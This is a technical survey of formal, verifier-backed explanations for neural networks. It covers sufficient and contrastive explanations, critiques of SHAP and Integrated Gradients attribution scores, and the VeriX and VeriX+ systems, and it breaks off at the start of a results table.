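# Formal guarantees for post-hoc explanations of deep neural networks

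## What a post-hoc explanation claims and what a certificate adds

A deep neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network gives one output for each input. An image classifier takes pixel values, returns a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Anyone who has the weights can compute that prediction exactly, but the weights are not an explanation of it that a person can follow.

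A post-hoc explanation is produced after training, without changing the network. Most methods are heuristics that rely on samples or approximations and provide no proof. Researchers in a smaller field, usually called formal or logic-based explainable AI, look for explanations that come with a certificate, which is a proof that the explanation holds for every input in a stated set.

Explanations come in several forms. A feature set lists the parts of an input, such as pixels or words, that determine the output. An attribution gives each feature a score meant to measure its contribution to the output. A circuit is a subnetwork said to produce a behaviour, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes algorithms that find circuits with proofs that hold over whole regions of inputs. A learned dictionary is a long list of patterns that a second network learns so that the first network's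 internal activity can be written as a sum of a few of them at a time.

A function of three yes-or-no features is small enough to check by hand and shows most of the difficulties. Let f = x1 OR (x2 AND x3), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The input to explain is (1,1,1), where f is 1. The last column of the table below gives the output of a simpler rule that always returns the value of x1.

| Input (x1, x2, x3) | f | The rule "copy x1" |
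|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0,0,1) | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1,0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1,1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1,0,0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0,1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1,0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1,1) | 1 | 1 |

### Sound, complete and faithful

An explanation is sound if all its claims are true of the network over the stated inputs, and complete if it accounts for all of the behaviour in question. *Why Not?* (2026), a paper on explaining the output of mission-planning software, makes much the same distinction. It requires a sound explanation to cite only constraints that are in the model, and a complete one to cover all the necessary conditions. For f, the statement "if x1 is 1, the output is 1" is sound over all eight inputs, but it is an incomplete account of when the output is 1 because (0,1,1) also gives 1. That input also makes the statement "the output is 1 exactly when x1 is 1" unsound.

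"Complete" has two other technical meanings in this literature, and neither implies the one above. In work on attribution, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) defines completeness as the requirement that the scores add up to the network's output at the input minus its output at a baseline, such as a black image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, still uses the word this way. With (0,0,0) as the baseline, complete scores for f at (1,1,1) must sum to 1. The scores (1, 0, 0) and (0, ½, ½) both do, although the first attributes the whole output to x1 and the second attributes none of it to x1. The other meaning applies to verifiers, the programs that produce certificates. A complete verifier always reaches a correct decision.

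Faithfulness is a looser notion. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) uses the common definition that a faithful explanation accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction, and reports the criticism that the field has no consistent formal definition. In practice, researchers treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and estimate it from samples. Dasgupta and Frost (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, divide it into two measurable properties and calculate how many samples an estimate requires.

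Other measures use a single altered input. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) restates one that keeps only the words an explanation selects, deletes the rest, and records how far the score of the predicted class falls. A false explanation can get a perfect result on this test. For example, the explanation that x1 alone is enough is false for the function "x1 AND (x2 equals x3)" at (1,1,1), because setting only one of the other features to 0 changes the output. But if the test sets both to 0, the output stays at 1 and the score does not fall.

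### The verification problem

A verification problem consists of a network, a region of inputs and a property. Solving it means either proving that the network's output has the property for every input in the region or finding a counterexample, an input in the region for which it does not. In a typical case from *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026), the region contains every image whose pixels each differ by at most 0.05 from those in an image of a handwritten 7, and the property is that the score for "7" stays above the score for every other digit. The region contains infinitely many images, so it is impossible to test them all.

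Verifiers sometimes fail to reach an answer. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) lists three possible results: holds, violated and unknown. A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the result is "holds". It is complete if it never returns "unknown" and every "violated" is correct. Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete because they use an over-approximation, an easily computed outer bound on the outputs the network could produce over the region. If the lowest possible score for "7" under the bound is above the highest possible score for every other digit, no image in the region can change the prediction. If the bounds overlap, the check is inconclusive, because the prediction may be stable and the bound too loose to show it. Exact methods avoid this problem, but Boumazouza and colleagues note that they quickly become intractable on realistic networks. In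 *Formal XAI*, slides for a talk on the field, Bassan puts the size of network that verifiers could handle at under 100 neurons in 2017 and around ten million in 2023–2025, which still left out state-of-the-art models.

A claim about every input is false if it fails on one, so agreement on samples does not prove it. The rule "copy x1" matches f on seven of the eight inputs, and five inputs drawn at random, with repeats allowed, all miss the exception 51% of the time. With twenty yes-or-no features and one exception among the 1,048,576 inputs, a thousand random draws all miss it 99.9% of the time.

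The same problem arises with continuous inputs. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2026) studies networks that add up one small function per feature. Users normally interpret these networks by plotting each function at sampled points, which can miss a dip between samples. A user may then conclude that fixing one feature guarantees a positive prediction, when another feature's function dips low enough to reverse it.

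Searching for counterexamples works better than random sampling, but failing to find any still doesn't prove that none exist. The annual competition for neural network verifiers includes a set of problems with counterexamples planted where the standard gradient-based search has difficulty finding them (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

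A certificate is only as reliable as the software that produces it, and *SoundnessBench* (2024) points out that a verifier with a sound design can still contain bugs. If one verifier reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, there is no easy way to tell whether the proof is correct. In the main track of the 2026 competition, the winning tool settled 3,164 problems, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. It had one result that Ladner and colleagues counted as incorrect or as missing its counterexample. Another tool had 94 such results, and an early, unfinished entrant had 955. Eight of the thirteen tools had at least one. In the longer term, the organisers aim to require tools to submit their proofs for checking.

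The network in the proof also differs from the network in use. Verifiers analyze a full-precision model, while the deployed version runs on particular hardware with rounded arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) exploits this difference to mislead every sound verifier its authors knew of.

### Sufficient explanations

A sufficient explanation of a prediction is a set of input features that, when held fixed, guarantees the prediction however the other features vary within a stated perturbation region. Formally, a set S is sufficient for the output of a network f at input x if f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x) for every z in the region, where the features in S keep their values from x and the rest take theirs from z. Checking whether a given set is sufficient is therefore a single verification problem.

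The set of all features is always sufficient, but it is useless as an explanation. Two notions of minimality rule it out whenever a smaller set is sufficient. A sufficient explanation is subset-minimal if no proper subset of it is sufficient. It is smallest, or cardinally minimal, if no other sufficient explanation has fewer features. Every smallest explanation is subset-minimal, but a subset-minimal explanation may not be smallest.

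It fails for f at (1,1,1). If the features outside a subset can take any values, {x1} is sufficient, since x1 = 1 makes the output 1 by itself. {x2,x3} is also sufficient, but neither x2 nor x3 is enough alone, because f outputs 0 at both (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). The subset-minimal explanations are therefore {x1} and {x2,x3}, and the smallest is {x1}. Boumazouza and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a toy classifier that has the same two explanations.

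The usual procedure for finding a subset-minimal explanation starts from the full set of features and tries to drop them one at a time, using the verifier to check whether the rest still suffice. It needs one query per feature, and the result depends on the order. If the procedure tries x1 first, it drops x1 because {x2,x3} still suffices, and it must then keep both x2 and x3. If it tries x2 or x3 first, it ends with {x1}. Finding the smallest explanation is much harder in general, and the number of queries can grow exponentially.

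Whether a set of features is a sufficient explanation also depends on the region. Suppose that at most one feature of (1,1,1) may change. The region then contains the original input, (0,1,1), (1,0,1) and (1,1,0), and f is 1 on all four, so the empty set is now a sufficient explanation. A certificate that no feature needs to be held fixed is correct here, but only because the region allows so few changes, since f does depend on its inputs.

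Two groups arrived at these definitions independently. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, converted probabilistic classifiers into decision diagrams and read off what logicians call prime implicants, which are subset-minimal sufficient conditions. One of their examples is a university admissions classifier with four features. An applicant who has all four is admitted, and that decision has three explanations of different lengths:

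- work experience and a good grade average
- work experience, a first application and a passed entrance exam
- a first application, a passed entrance exam and a good grade average

In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018, published at AAAI 2019), Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva took a more general approach by encoding a model as a set of constraints and using a solver to answer the sufficiency queries. This works for any model that such constraints can express. The neural networks in their experiments each had a single hidden layer of at most 20 neurons. They called the results abductive explanations, now the more common term. In *Trustable Explainable AI* (2026), Marques-Silva confirms that the two definitions are equivalent. He also sees no observable progress since 2019 on neural networks when the free features may take any value. Research has moved instead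 to explanations that hold within some distance of the input.

### What would flip the output

A person refused a loan may care less about which facts suffice for the refusal than about which facts would have to be different for the loan to be approved. A contrastive explanation identifies a minimal set of features whose change can alter the prediction while all other features stay fixed.

Changing any single feature of (1,1,1) leaves the output of f at 1. Changing x1 alone gives (0,1,1), where the output is still 1. Changing x2, x3 or both also leaves the output at 1, because x1 is still 1. Changing x1 and x2 gives (0,0,1), and changing x1 and x3 gives (0,1,0). The output is 0 at both points, so the contrastive explanations are {x1,x2} and {x1,x3}.

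The two families determine each other through minimal hitting sets. A hitting set of a family shares at least one element with every set in the family, and it is minimal if no proper subset of it is also a hitting set. Both {x1,x2} and {x1,x3} contain x1, and x2 and x3 together also hit both, so the minimal hitting sets are {x1} and {x2,x3}. These are exactly the subset-minimal sufficient explanations. Conversely, hitting both {x1} and {x2,x3} takes x1 and either x2 or x3, which gives back {x1,x2} and {x1,x3}.

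Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that this holds for every instance, building on a result about fault diagnosis that Raymond Reiter published in the 1980s. A set S of features is not sufficient when some change to the features outside S flips the output. This happens when S contains no feature from some contrastive explanation. The sufficient sets are therefore those that share at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, and the minimal ones are the minimal hitting sets.

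Algorithms can use the duality to list all the explanations of a prediction, which matters for completeness. Marques-Silva calls a feature relevant if it occurs in some sufficient explanation and necessary if it occurs in all of them. All three features of f are relevant at (1,1,1), and none is necessary. A user who sees only {x1} would probably guess that x1 is necessary and that x2 and x3 are irrelevant.

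### A true explanation read as a false model

The certificate for {x1} guarantees that the output is 1 on all four inputs with x1 = 1. It does not cover inputs with x1 = 0. The proof is correct, but the natural summary, "x1 decides", adds an unproved converse, that the output is 0 whenever x1 is 0. This turns the guarantee into a model of the whole function, the rule "copy x1", which is right on seven inputs and wrong at (0,1,1).

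The model is right on seven of the eight possible inputs, so its accuracy is 7/8 if all eight are equally common. If most inputs in use have x1 = 0 and the other two features equal to 1, the same model is wrong most of the time.

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, distinguish local sufficient reasons, which apply to one input, from global ones, which must be sufficient at every input. A global reason avoids this misreading, but they observe that it often includes nearly all the features, which makes it less informative. For f it includes all three, because each feature changes the output for some values of the other two: x1 does when x2 and x3 are both 0, x2 when x1 is 0 and x3 is 1, and x3 when x1 is 0 and x2 is 1.

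*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) argues that an interpretation is by definition an approximation, so it loses information and must be wrong on some inputs. This is a fair description of any explanation much smaller than its network, but it does not hold for every function. For example, listing both subset-minimal explanations of f at (1,1,1), and adding that the output is 0 when neither condition is met, reproduces f exactly, though the reader then has three features to read instead of one.

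### Three reasons to prefer the shorter account

Parsimony means preferring the explanation or model with fewer parts, features or bits, and so choosing the shorter of two candidates that fit equally well.

One reason to prefer {x1} to {x2,x3} is that it is smaller. In the paper that introduced abductive explanations, Ignatiev and colleagues remark that people generally accept that small explanations are easier for human decision makers to understand. Both explanations have certificates, so choosing {x1} sacrifices no soundness, but a reader who sees only {x1} won't learn that {x2,x3} also guarantees the same output.

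Another reason is statistical reliability. There are fewer short rules than long ones, so a short rule that fits a limited sample well is less likely to have done so by luck. Learning theory uses this to bound how often a rule will err on new inputs from the same source. These bounds allow some error, so they can hold for the rule "copy x1", which is wrong one time in eight when all inputs are equally likely. They don't help choose between {x1} and {x2,x3}, since neither is based on a sample.

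The remaining reason is a belief that the truth is simple, which here means that the network computes something short. This is a claim about the network, and it can be false. For f, it would lead us to choose "copy x1" over the correct formula, and readability and a good score on samples would both seem to support that choice. A verifier asked whether f equals x1 on all eight inputs would return the counterexample (0,1,1).

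## Attribution scores that satisfy axioms but can mislead

Researchers usually justify the two best-known attribution methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, with axioms, which are conditions that a fair division of credit should meet. The axioms constrain how the scores relate to each other and to the output, but users tend to ask other questions, such as whether a higher income would have got their loan approved.

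### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the earnings of a group among its members. A value function v gives the amount v(S) that each subset S of the players can earn. The share of player i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where n is the number of players and the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i. This equals the average amount that i adds on arrival if the players arrive one at a time and all orders are equally likely.

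In a prediction, the features are the players. SHAP, a tool that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, defines v(S) as the model's average output when the features in S keep their values and the others vary. For f = x1 OR (x2 AND x3) at the input (1,1,1), with all eight inputs equally likely, the average output is 5/8 when no feature is fixed. It rises to 3/4 if only x2 or only x3 is fixed, and to 1 if x1 is fixed or if x2 and x3 both are.

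| Order of fixing | Added by x1 | Added by x2 | Added by x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 |
| x3, x2, x1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| **Average** | **5/24** | **1/12** | **1/12** |

The scores sum to 3/8, which is the output of 1 minus the average output of 5/8. This property is called completeness in work on attribution and efficiency in game theory. *A Characteristic Function for Shapley-Value-Based Attribution of Anomaly Scores* (2020) lists it alongside symmetry, which gives equal scores to features that contribute equally, and the dummy property, which gives zero to a feature that contributes nothing. A fourth axiom, linearity, requires each feature's score in the sum of two games to equal the sum of its scores in the separate games. For a fixed v, the Shapley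 value is the only division that satisfies all four axioms.

None of them concerns what happens when a feature changes. In the example, x1 has by far the largest score, but changing x1 alone leaves the output at 1.

The axioms also apply to v, which may depend on the data as well as the model. If x2 always equals x1 in the data, and v averages only over inputs that occur, then fixing x2 also fixes x1. As a result, x2 gets half the credit for the output of a model that returns x1 and never uses x2. Most implementations avoid this by drawing the free features independently of the fixed ones, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) point out in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that Lundberg and Lee's original definition conditioned on the fixed features.

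### Integrated Gradients

The gradient of a network at an input gives the rate at which the output changes with each feature. It can be close to zero where the output has levelled off, even for a feature that did much to raise it. Integrated Gradients therefore adds up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline x̄ to the input x:

IG_j = (x_j − x̄_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (x̄ + α(x − x̄)) dα.

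The function f has no gradient because its inputs can only be 0 or 1, but the polynomial x1 + x2x3 − x1x2x3 matches f on all eight inputs and is differentiable everywhere. At the point (α, α, α) on the line from (0,0,0) to (1,1,1), its derivative is 1 − α² with respect to x1 and α − α² with respect to each of x2 and x3. Integrating these from α = 0 to α = 1 gives scores of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which sum to 1, as completeness requires with this baseline.

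SHAP gave x1 a score of 5/24, and Integrated Gradients gives it 2/3, although both sets of scores satisfy completeness. The difference comes entirely from the baseline, since Shapley values computed against (0,0,0) would also be 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

Bilodeau and colleagues note that the original completeness claim for Integrated Gradients, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, is false in general. It holds under certain conditions on the network, such as continuous differentiability.

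### Why the scores can be uninformative about local behaviour

Researchers often read attribution scores as answers to "what if" questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero as meaning that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival measure. They proved that such readings are unreliable for every method that is both complete and linear.

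In their set-up, a user wants to know which of two ways the output behaves, for example rising or falling, when feature j moves by at most δ from its current value and the other features stay fixed. The user sees only the scores and chooses an answer using a rule, which may be randomised. This is a hypothesis test with "rising" as the null hypothesis. The rule's specificity is the probability that it answers "rising" for the rising model on which it does worst. Its sensitivity is the probability that it answers "falling" for the falling model on which it does worst. Any rule that ignores the scores has a specificity and sensitivity that add up to 1. For example, flipping a fair coin gives 0.5 for both.

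The theorem is that no rule based on complete and linear scores can have a higher sum than that. It uses a limited form of linearity: if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score must depend only on its own function. There are two assumptions:

- The baseline gives some weight to values of feature j outside the small interval around its current value.
- The class of possible models includes functions that show either behaviour inside the interval and continue in straight pieces outside it.

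ReLU networks, which compute piecewise linear functions, meet the second condition if they are moderately large. Linear models do not meet it, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients describe these models correctly.

The proof uses models that depend only on feature j. By completeness, the score of j is the output at the current value minus the average output over the baseline. We can choose any behaviour inside the interval and continue it outside with a straight line. Changing the line's slope changes the average but nothing inside the interval, so a suitable slope can produce any score. We can therefore build one model that rises inside the interval and another that falls there, both with a score of zero for j. The other features also score zero because neither model uses them. A rule that uses only these scores must output "falling" with the same probability p for both models, so its specificity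 is at most 1 − p and its sensitivity at most p.

Two models of a single feature show the same problem, with a baseline of 0 and a current value of 1. The first model outputs x. The second outputs 2x up to x = 0.75 and then falls with a slope of −2. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the current value, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But a small increase in the feature raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The ordinary gradient, which is not complete, distinguishes the models because it is 1 for the first and −2 for the second. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always detect whether a model is sensitive to a feature over a small enough interval, while methods that are complete and linear still do no better than guessing.

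This is a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce the models used in the proof, so the paper also gives an average-case result. With a suitable baseline and models of the form ax^n − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution, the score and the slope at x = 1 have different signs more than a quarter of the time.

### Tests on trained networks, and asking the question directly

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on three image datasets and five tabular datasets, which covered subjects such as credit approval and the age of abalone. They trained ten networks per dataset from different random seeds and explained 20 test examples for each network. To find the true answers, they moved one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the output at 20 points.

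One task was to say whether raising or lowering the feature gives the higher average output, which is what a rejected loan applicant would want to know. The other was to say whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature, as one might ask about a watermark on an X-ray. For almost every dataset and task, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing at all 40 decision thresholds. The gradient and two other local methods, SmoothGrad and LIME, did much better on some of the tabular data. On images, all the methods performed close to random guessing.

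The tabular results are stronger evidence against SHAP and Integrated Gradients than the image results, because simpler methods show that the tabular tasks were sometimes solvable. In the image experiments, each feature was a single pixel, and the researchers could only approximate SHAP by masking groups of pixels.

Their remedy is to define the question precisely and then evaluate the model on inputs that bear on it. Suppose we want to detect whether the output changes by at least ε when a feature moves by up to δ, and we know that the output never changes faster than L times the input. We can try n random values in the interval and answer "yes" if we see a change. This never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability at least

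1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n.

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five evaluations are enough for 92%. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 for 90%. A "no" is still inferred from samples, whereas a verifier could settle the question for every value in the interval.

Earlier tests checked the more basic requirement that an attribution depend on the trained network at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, and separately trained classifiers on shuffled labels. Saliency maps, which show the score of each pixel as an image, changed as they should for plain gradients and for GradCAM, a method based on the last convolutional layer. Maps from Guided Backpropagation,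 which discards negative gradients, hardly changed when the weights did, and they resembled the output of an edge detector. With Integrated Gradients, a bird was still recognisable after several blocks of layers had random weights, although the signs of the scores had changed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the results depend on the data, and that Guided Backpropagation passes when the images contain several objects and only one determines the label. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) extended the tests to learned dictionaries of features and found that dictionaries from random networks can score about as well on interpretability as those from trained ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison with random networks into a formal hypothesis test, but calls passing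 it a low bar.

### Irrelevant features with large scores

Another line of criticism is that Shapley values can disagree with sufficient explanations. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two binary features. If x1 is 1, the output is 1. If x1 is 0, the output is 1.5 when x2 is 1 and −0.5 when x2 is 0. At the input (1,1), fixing x1 guarantees the output whatever the value of x2, so {x1} is the only subset-minimal sufficient explanation. But the Shapley value is 0 for x1 and 0.25 for x2.

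The score of x1 is zero because two effects cancel. The average output is 0.75 when nothing is fixed. Fixing x1 first raises it to 1, a gain of 0.25. Fixing x2 first raises it to 1.25, and then fixing x1 lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25. No axiom fails. The scores sum to 1 − 0.75, and x2 is not a dummy, since it affects the output when x1 is 0.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, described a decision tree with four yes-or-no features. It outputs 1 when x1 is 0 and exactly one of the other features is 1. At (0,0,0,0) the output is 0. Changing only x1 leaves it at 0, but changing any one of the other features flips it to 1. The Shapley value of x1 is 0.1719, and each of the others gets −0.1198, so x1 has the largest score in absolute terms even though it is the only feature that no minimal explanation contains.

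They then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four such features. In 61.72% of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one on at least one input. This happened in 105,184 of the 1,048,544 individual predictions (one per input per function), or about 10%. An irrelevant feature had the largest score in only 0.16% of predictions. These figures weight every possible function equally, so they are weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in networks trained on real data.

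*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such functions exist for any number of yes-or-no variables, so the problem is not confined to small examples. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the counterexamples beyond yes-or-no outputs, and Létoffé and colleagues describe a counterexample with real-valued features and a continuous output.

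Whether the scores are wrong depends on how we interpret them. In the four-feature example, learning that x1 is 0 doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8, and x1's positive score correctly reflects that. But it misleads anyone who reads the scores as a ranking of the features that determined this prediction. Marques-Silva and Huang defend their standard of relevance partly by citing Occam's razor. They also argue, more convincingly, that an irrelevant feature can take any value without changing the prediction, as long as the features in a minimal explanation stay fixed.

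### Changing the value function

In 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang called the use of Shapley values for explanation fundamentally flawed. The main defence of Shapley values came from the same group in 2024, when Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva argued in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* that the fault lies in the value function, not Shapley's formula. *The Explanation Game* (2025) and Marques-Silva's 2026 overview repeat this view.

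Their replacement sets v(S) to 1 if S is a sufficient explanation and to 0 otherwise. It resembles older measures of voting power, in which a coalition either wins or loses. The new scores are 1 and 0 in the two-feature example. In the four-feature tree, x1 scores 0 and the other three features score 1/3 each. For f at (1,1,1), the scores are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

With this value function, a feature scores zero exactly when no subset-minimal sufficient explanation contains it, so changing a zero-scoring feature alone cannot change the prediction. A high score does not guarantee that changing the feature alone can change the prediction, as x1 in f shows. The scores always sum to 1 rather than to the output minus its average, so they are not complete in the attribution sense and the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not cover them.

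The guarantee takes a lot of computation because computing each v(S) means solving a verification problem. nuSHAP, a tool based on the new definition, estimates the scores by sampling. For complex models, it also checks sufficiency only on a sample of inputs, so a score of zero no longer rules out an effect on other inputs.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features from nuSHAP with those from SHAP, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. The mean overlap was 0.84 for a decision tree on a small dataset of iris flowers, but rounded to 0.00 for a convolutional network on handwritten digits. Their conclusion that there is essentially no correlation between the tools is too strong for the small decision trees. The comparison also can't show which ranking is more useful. On the digits, nuSHAP took 49 seconds on average and SHAP took 281.

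### Rankings that change when a model is retrained

All the results so far concern one fixed model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider what happens to a ranking of features when the model is trained again. They define three requirements:

- A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's scores do.
- A stable ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
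- A complete ranking orders every pair of features. This use of "complete" has nothing to do with scores that add up.

They prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if the models have a property they call the Rashomon property. This means that for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that scores the first higher and another that scores the second higher. A complete ranking has to rank one of the two features higher, and a stable ranking has to keep that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

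The result follows almost directly from the definitions, since a single fixed ranking can't match two models that disagree. Correlation matters only as a reason to expect the Rashomon property, not in the proof itself, and the argument for expecting that property is less complete. The paper argues that any random training procedure that treats correlated features symmetrically will have the property, but acknowledges that one step, which rules out exact ties, is informal. For neural networks, it claims the result only if training makes one feature in each correlated group dominant. The evidence that the problem is common in practice is stronger, since the paper reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

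The paper comes with 305 theorems and lemmas in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The formalisation assumes 16 axioms. The core impossibility theorem uses none of them and takes the Rashomon property as a hypothesis, so the Lean proof confirms an argument that was already easy to check by hand. It does not show that any particular network has the property.

The numerical results depend more heavily on the axioms. For boosted trees, which add many small decision trees together, assumptions about how often the trees split on each feature imply that the dominant feature's score is 1/(1 − ρ²) times its partner's, where ρ is the correlation between the two features. At ρ = 0.9 the factor is 5.26. When Caraker and colleagues counted splits in trained models, the ratio was 1.99 for trees with a single split and 1.30 for trees of depth three. The formal proof is correct,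 but its assumptions describe the software poorly, and Caraker and colleagues treat the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction. They also misdescribe an earlier theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although SHAP has both.

It is still possible to rank the features in one trained network faithfully. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP scores over 25 or more retrained models and reporting ties between interchangeable features. The averaged scores describe what the training procedure tends to produce, which is useful to a researcher studying the data, but they could be wrong about the particular model used to refuse someone a loan.

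An attribution axiom guarantees a property of the scoring rule. For example, completeness guarantees that the scores 5/24, 1/12 and 1/12 sum to 3/8. But we have to evaluate f at (0,1,1) to find out whether changing x1 would change the output.

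## Verified sufficient pixels for image classifiers

Unlike attribution scores, a sufficient explanation identifies parts of an input that guarantee the output. For a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, finding a small sufficient set of pixels can take hundreds of verifier checks. Since 2022, researchers have built several systems that find such sets for image classifiers, mostly by reducing the number of checks or the computation each one needs.

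### How VeriX selects pixels

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VERIX*, described the system that the later ones build on or compare themselves with. VeriX takes a network, an image and a number ε, which is the most that any pixel may change. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), an ε of 5% lets each pixel move up or down by 0.05. It runs the usual one-at-a-time procedure as a loop:

1. Put the pixels in some order, and start with no free pixels.
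2. Take the next pixel and add it provisionally to the free pixels.
3. Use the verifier to check whether the prediction can change when all the free pixels vary by up to ε at the same time and the others keep their values.
4. If the verifier proves that it cannot, leave the pixel free. Otherwise fix the pixel permanently and add it to the explanation.
5. Go back to step 2 until no pixels are left.

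Wu and colleagues illustrate this with an input of nine features. The first three pass the check. Freeing the fourth as well could change the prediction, so it goes into the explanation. The fifth and eighth also fail the check, while the sixth, seventh and ninth pass, so the explanation consists of features 4, 5 and 8.

The result is sound because the last successful check covered all six free features varying together. It is also subset-minimal. When the check on feature 5 failed, the verifier found an input that differed from the original only in features 1, 2, 3 and 5 and received a different label. Features 1, 2 and 3 are still free at the end, so removing feature 5 from the explanation would allow that input again. The same argument works for every feature in the explanation because the set of free features only grows. VeriX can therefore return a counterexample with each pixel it keeps.

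Soundness requires only a sound verifier, but minimality also requires a complete one. If the verifier runs out of time or returns "unknown", VeriX keeps the pixel. The guarantee still holds, but the explanation may include unnecessary pixels. When Wu and colleagues replaced the exact verifier with a fast over-approximation, the average explanation of a digit grew from 181 pixels to 331.

### Digits, road signs and runways

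The digit classifier in these experiments had two hidden layers of ten units each and an accuracy of 92%. With ε at 5%, VeriX kept 181 of the 784 pixels on average and took 175 seconds per image. The road sign classifier was a small convolutional network that distinguished ten types of sign with 94% accuracy. With ε at 0.5%, VeriX kept 357 of the 1,024 pixels and took 854 seconds.

The runway images came from a camera on the wing of a taxiing aircraft and were cropped and reduced to 27 by 54 pixels. A network with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline from these images, with an average error of 0.82 metres. Because the output is a number, the guarantee is that the estimate stays within a chosen tolerance. The explanations included much of the centreline and the outline of a more distant line, but also some bare ground, which Wu and colleagues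 interpret as a check that no line is there. In a separate timing test with ε at 3%, an explanation took 115 seconds for a network with two layers of ten units and almost two and a half hours for a convolutional network.

Heuristic methods are much faster. Anchors, which samples to find a nearly sufficient set of image segments, took 13 seconds per digit. To test its explanations, Wu and colleagues kept the selected segments and overlaid the rest with other images from the dataset. The prediction stayed the same across 1,000 overlays for only 37 of 100 digits and 15 of 100 road signs. This is a harsher test than VeriX had to pass, since an overlay can change a pixel by far more than 5%. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) made a more direct comparison and found that the sets from Anchors were sufficient for 25% of digits, 17% of road signs and 3% of images from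 CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles.

### The order changes the explanation

The loop can reach many different explanations of the same prediction, depending on the order in which it tests pixels. Wu and colleagues ran VeriX with 100 random orders on each of ten digits and got explanations of many sizes. Their own rule is to alter each pixel separately, record how much the score of the predicted class changes, and test the least sensitive pixels first. These pixels are the least likely to bring the prediction close to changing, so the loop can usually free more of them before it starts to fail. This rule almost always gave a smaller explanation than a random order, with an average of 181 pixels per digit compared with 294.

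VeriX+, which Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, has a better rule for choosing the order in which to test pixels. For each pixel, it computes a guaranteed lower bound on the predicted class's score when only that pixel varies by up to ε. It then tests the pixels with the highest bounds first.

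VeriX+ also saves time by testing pixels in batches. It takes half of the remaining pixels and checks whether they can all vary together with those already free. If so, that one check frees them all. If not, VeriX+ splits the batch and tries again. For a given order, this produces the same explanation as testing the pixels one at a time. On the convolutional digit network, batches and a smaller change (checking the most likely rival classes first) reduced the time from 439 to 46 seconds without changing the explanations. The table shows the averages with the new order as well. The region was 5% for digits and 1% for the other images.

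| Network | VeriX: pixels kept | VeriX: seconds | VeriX+: pixels kept | VeriX+: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
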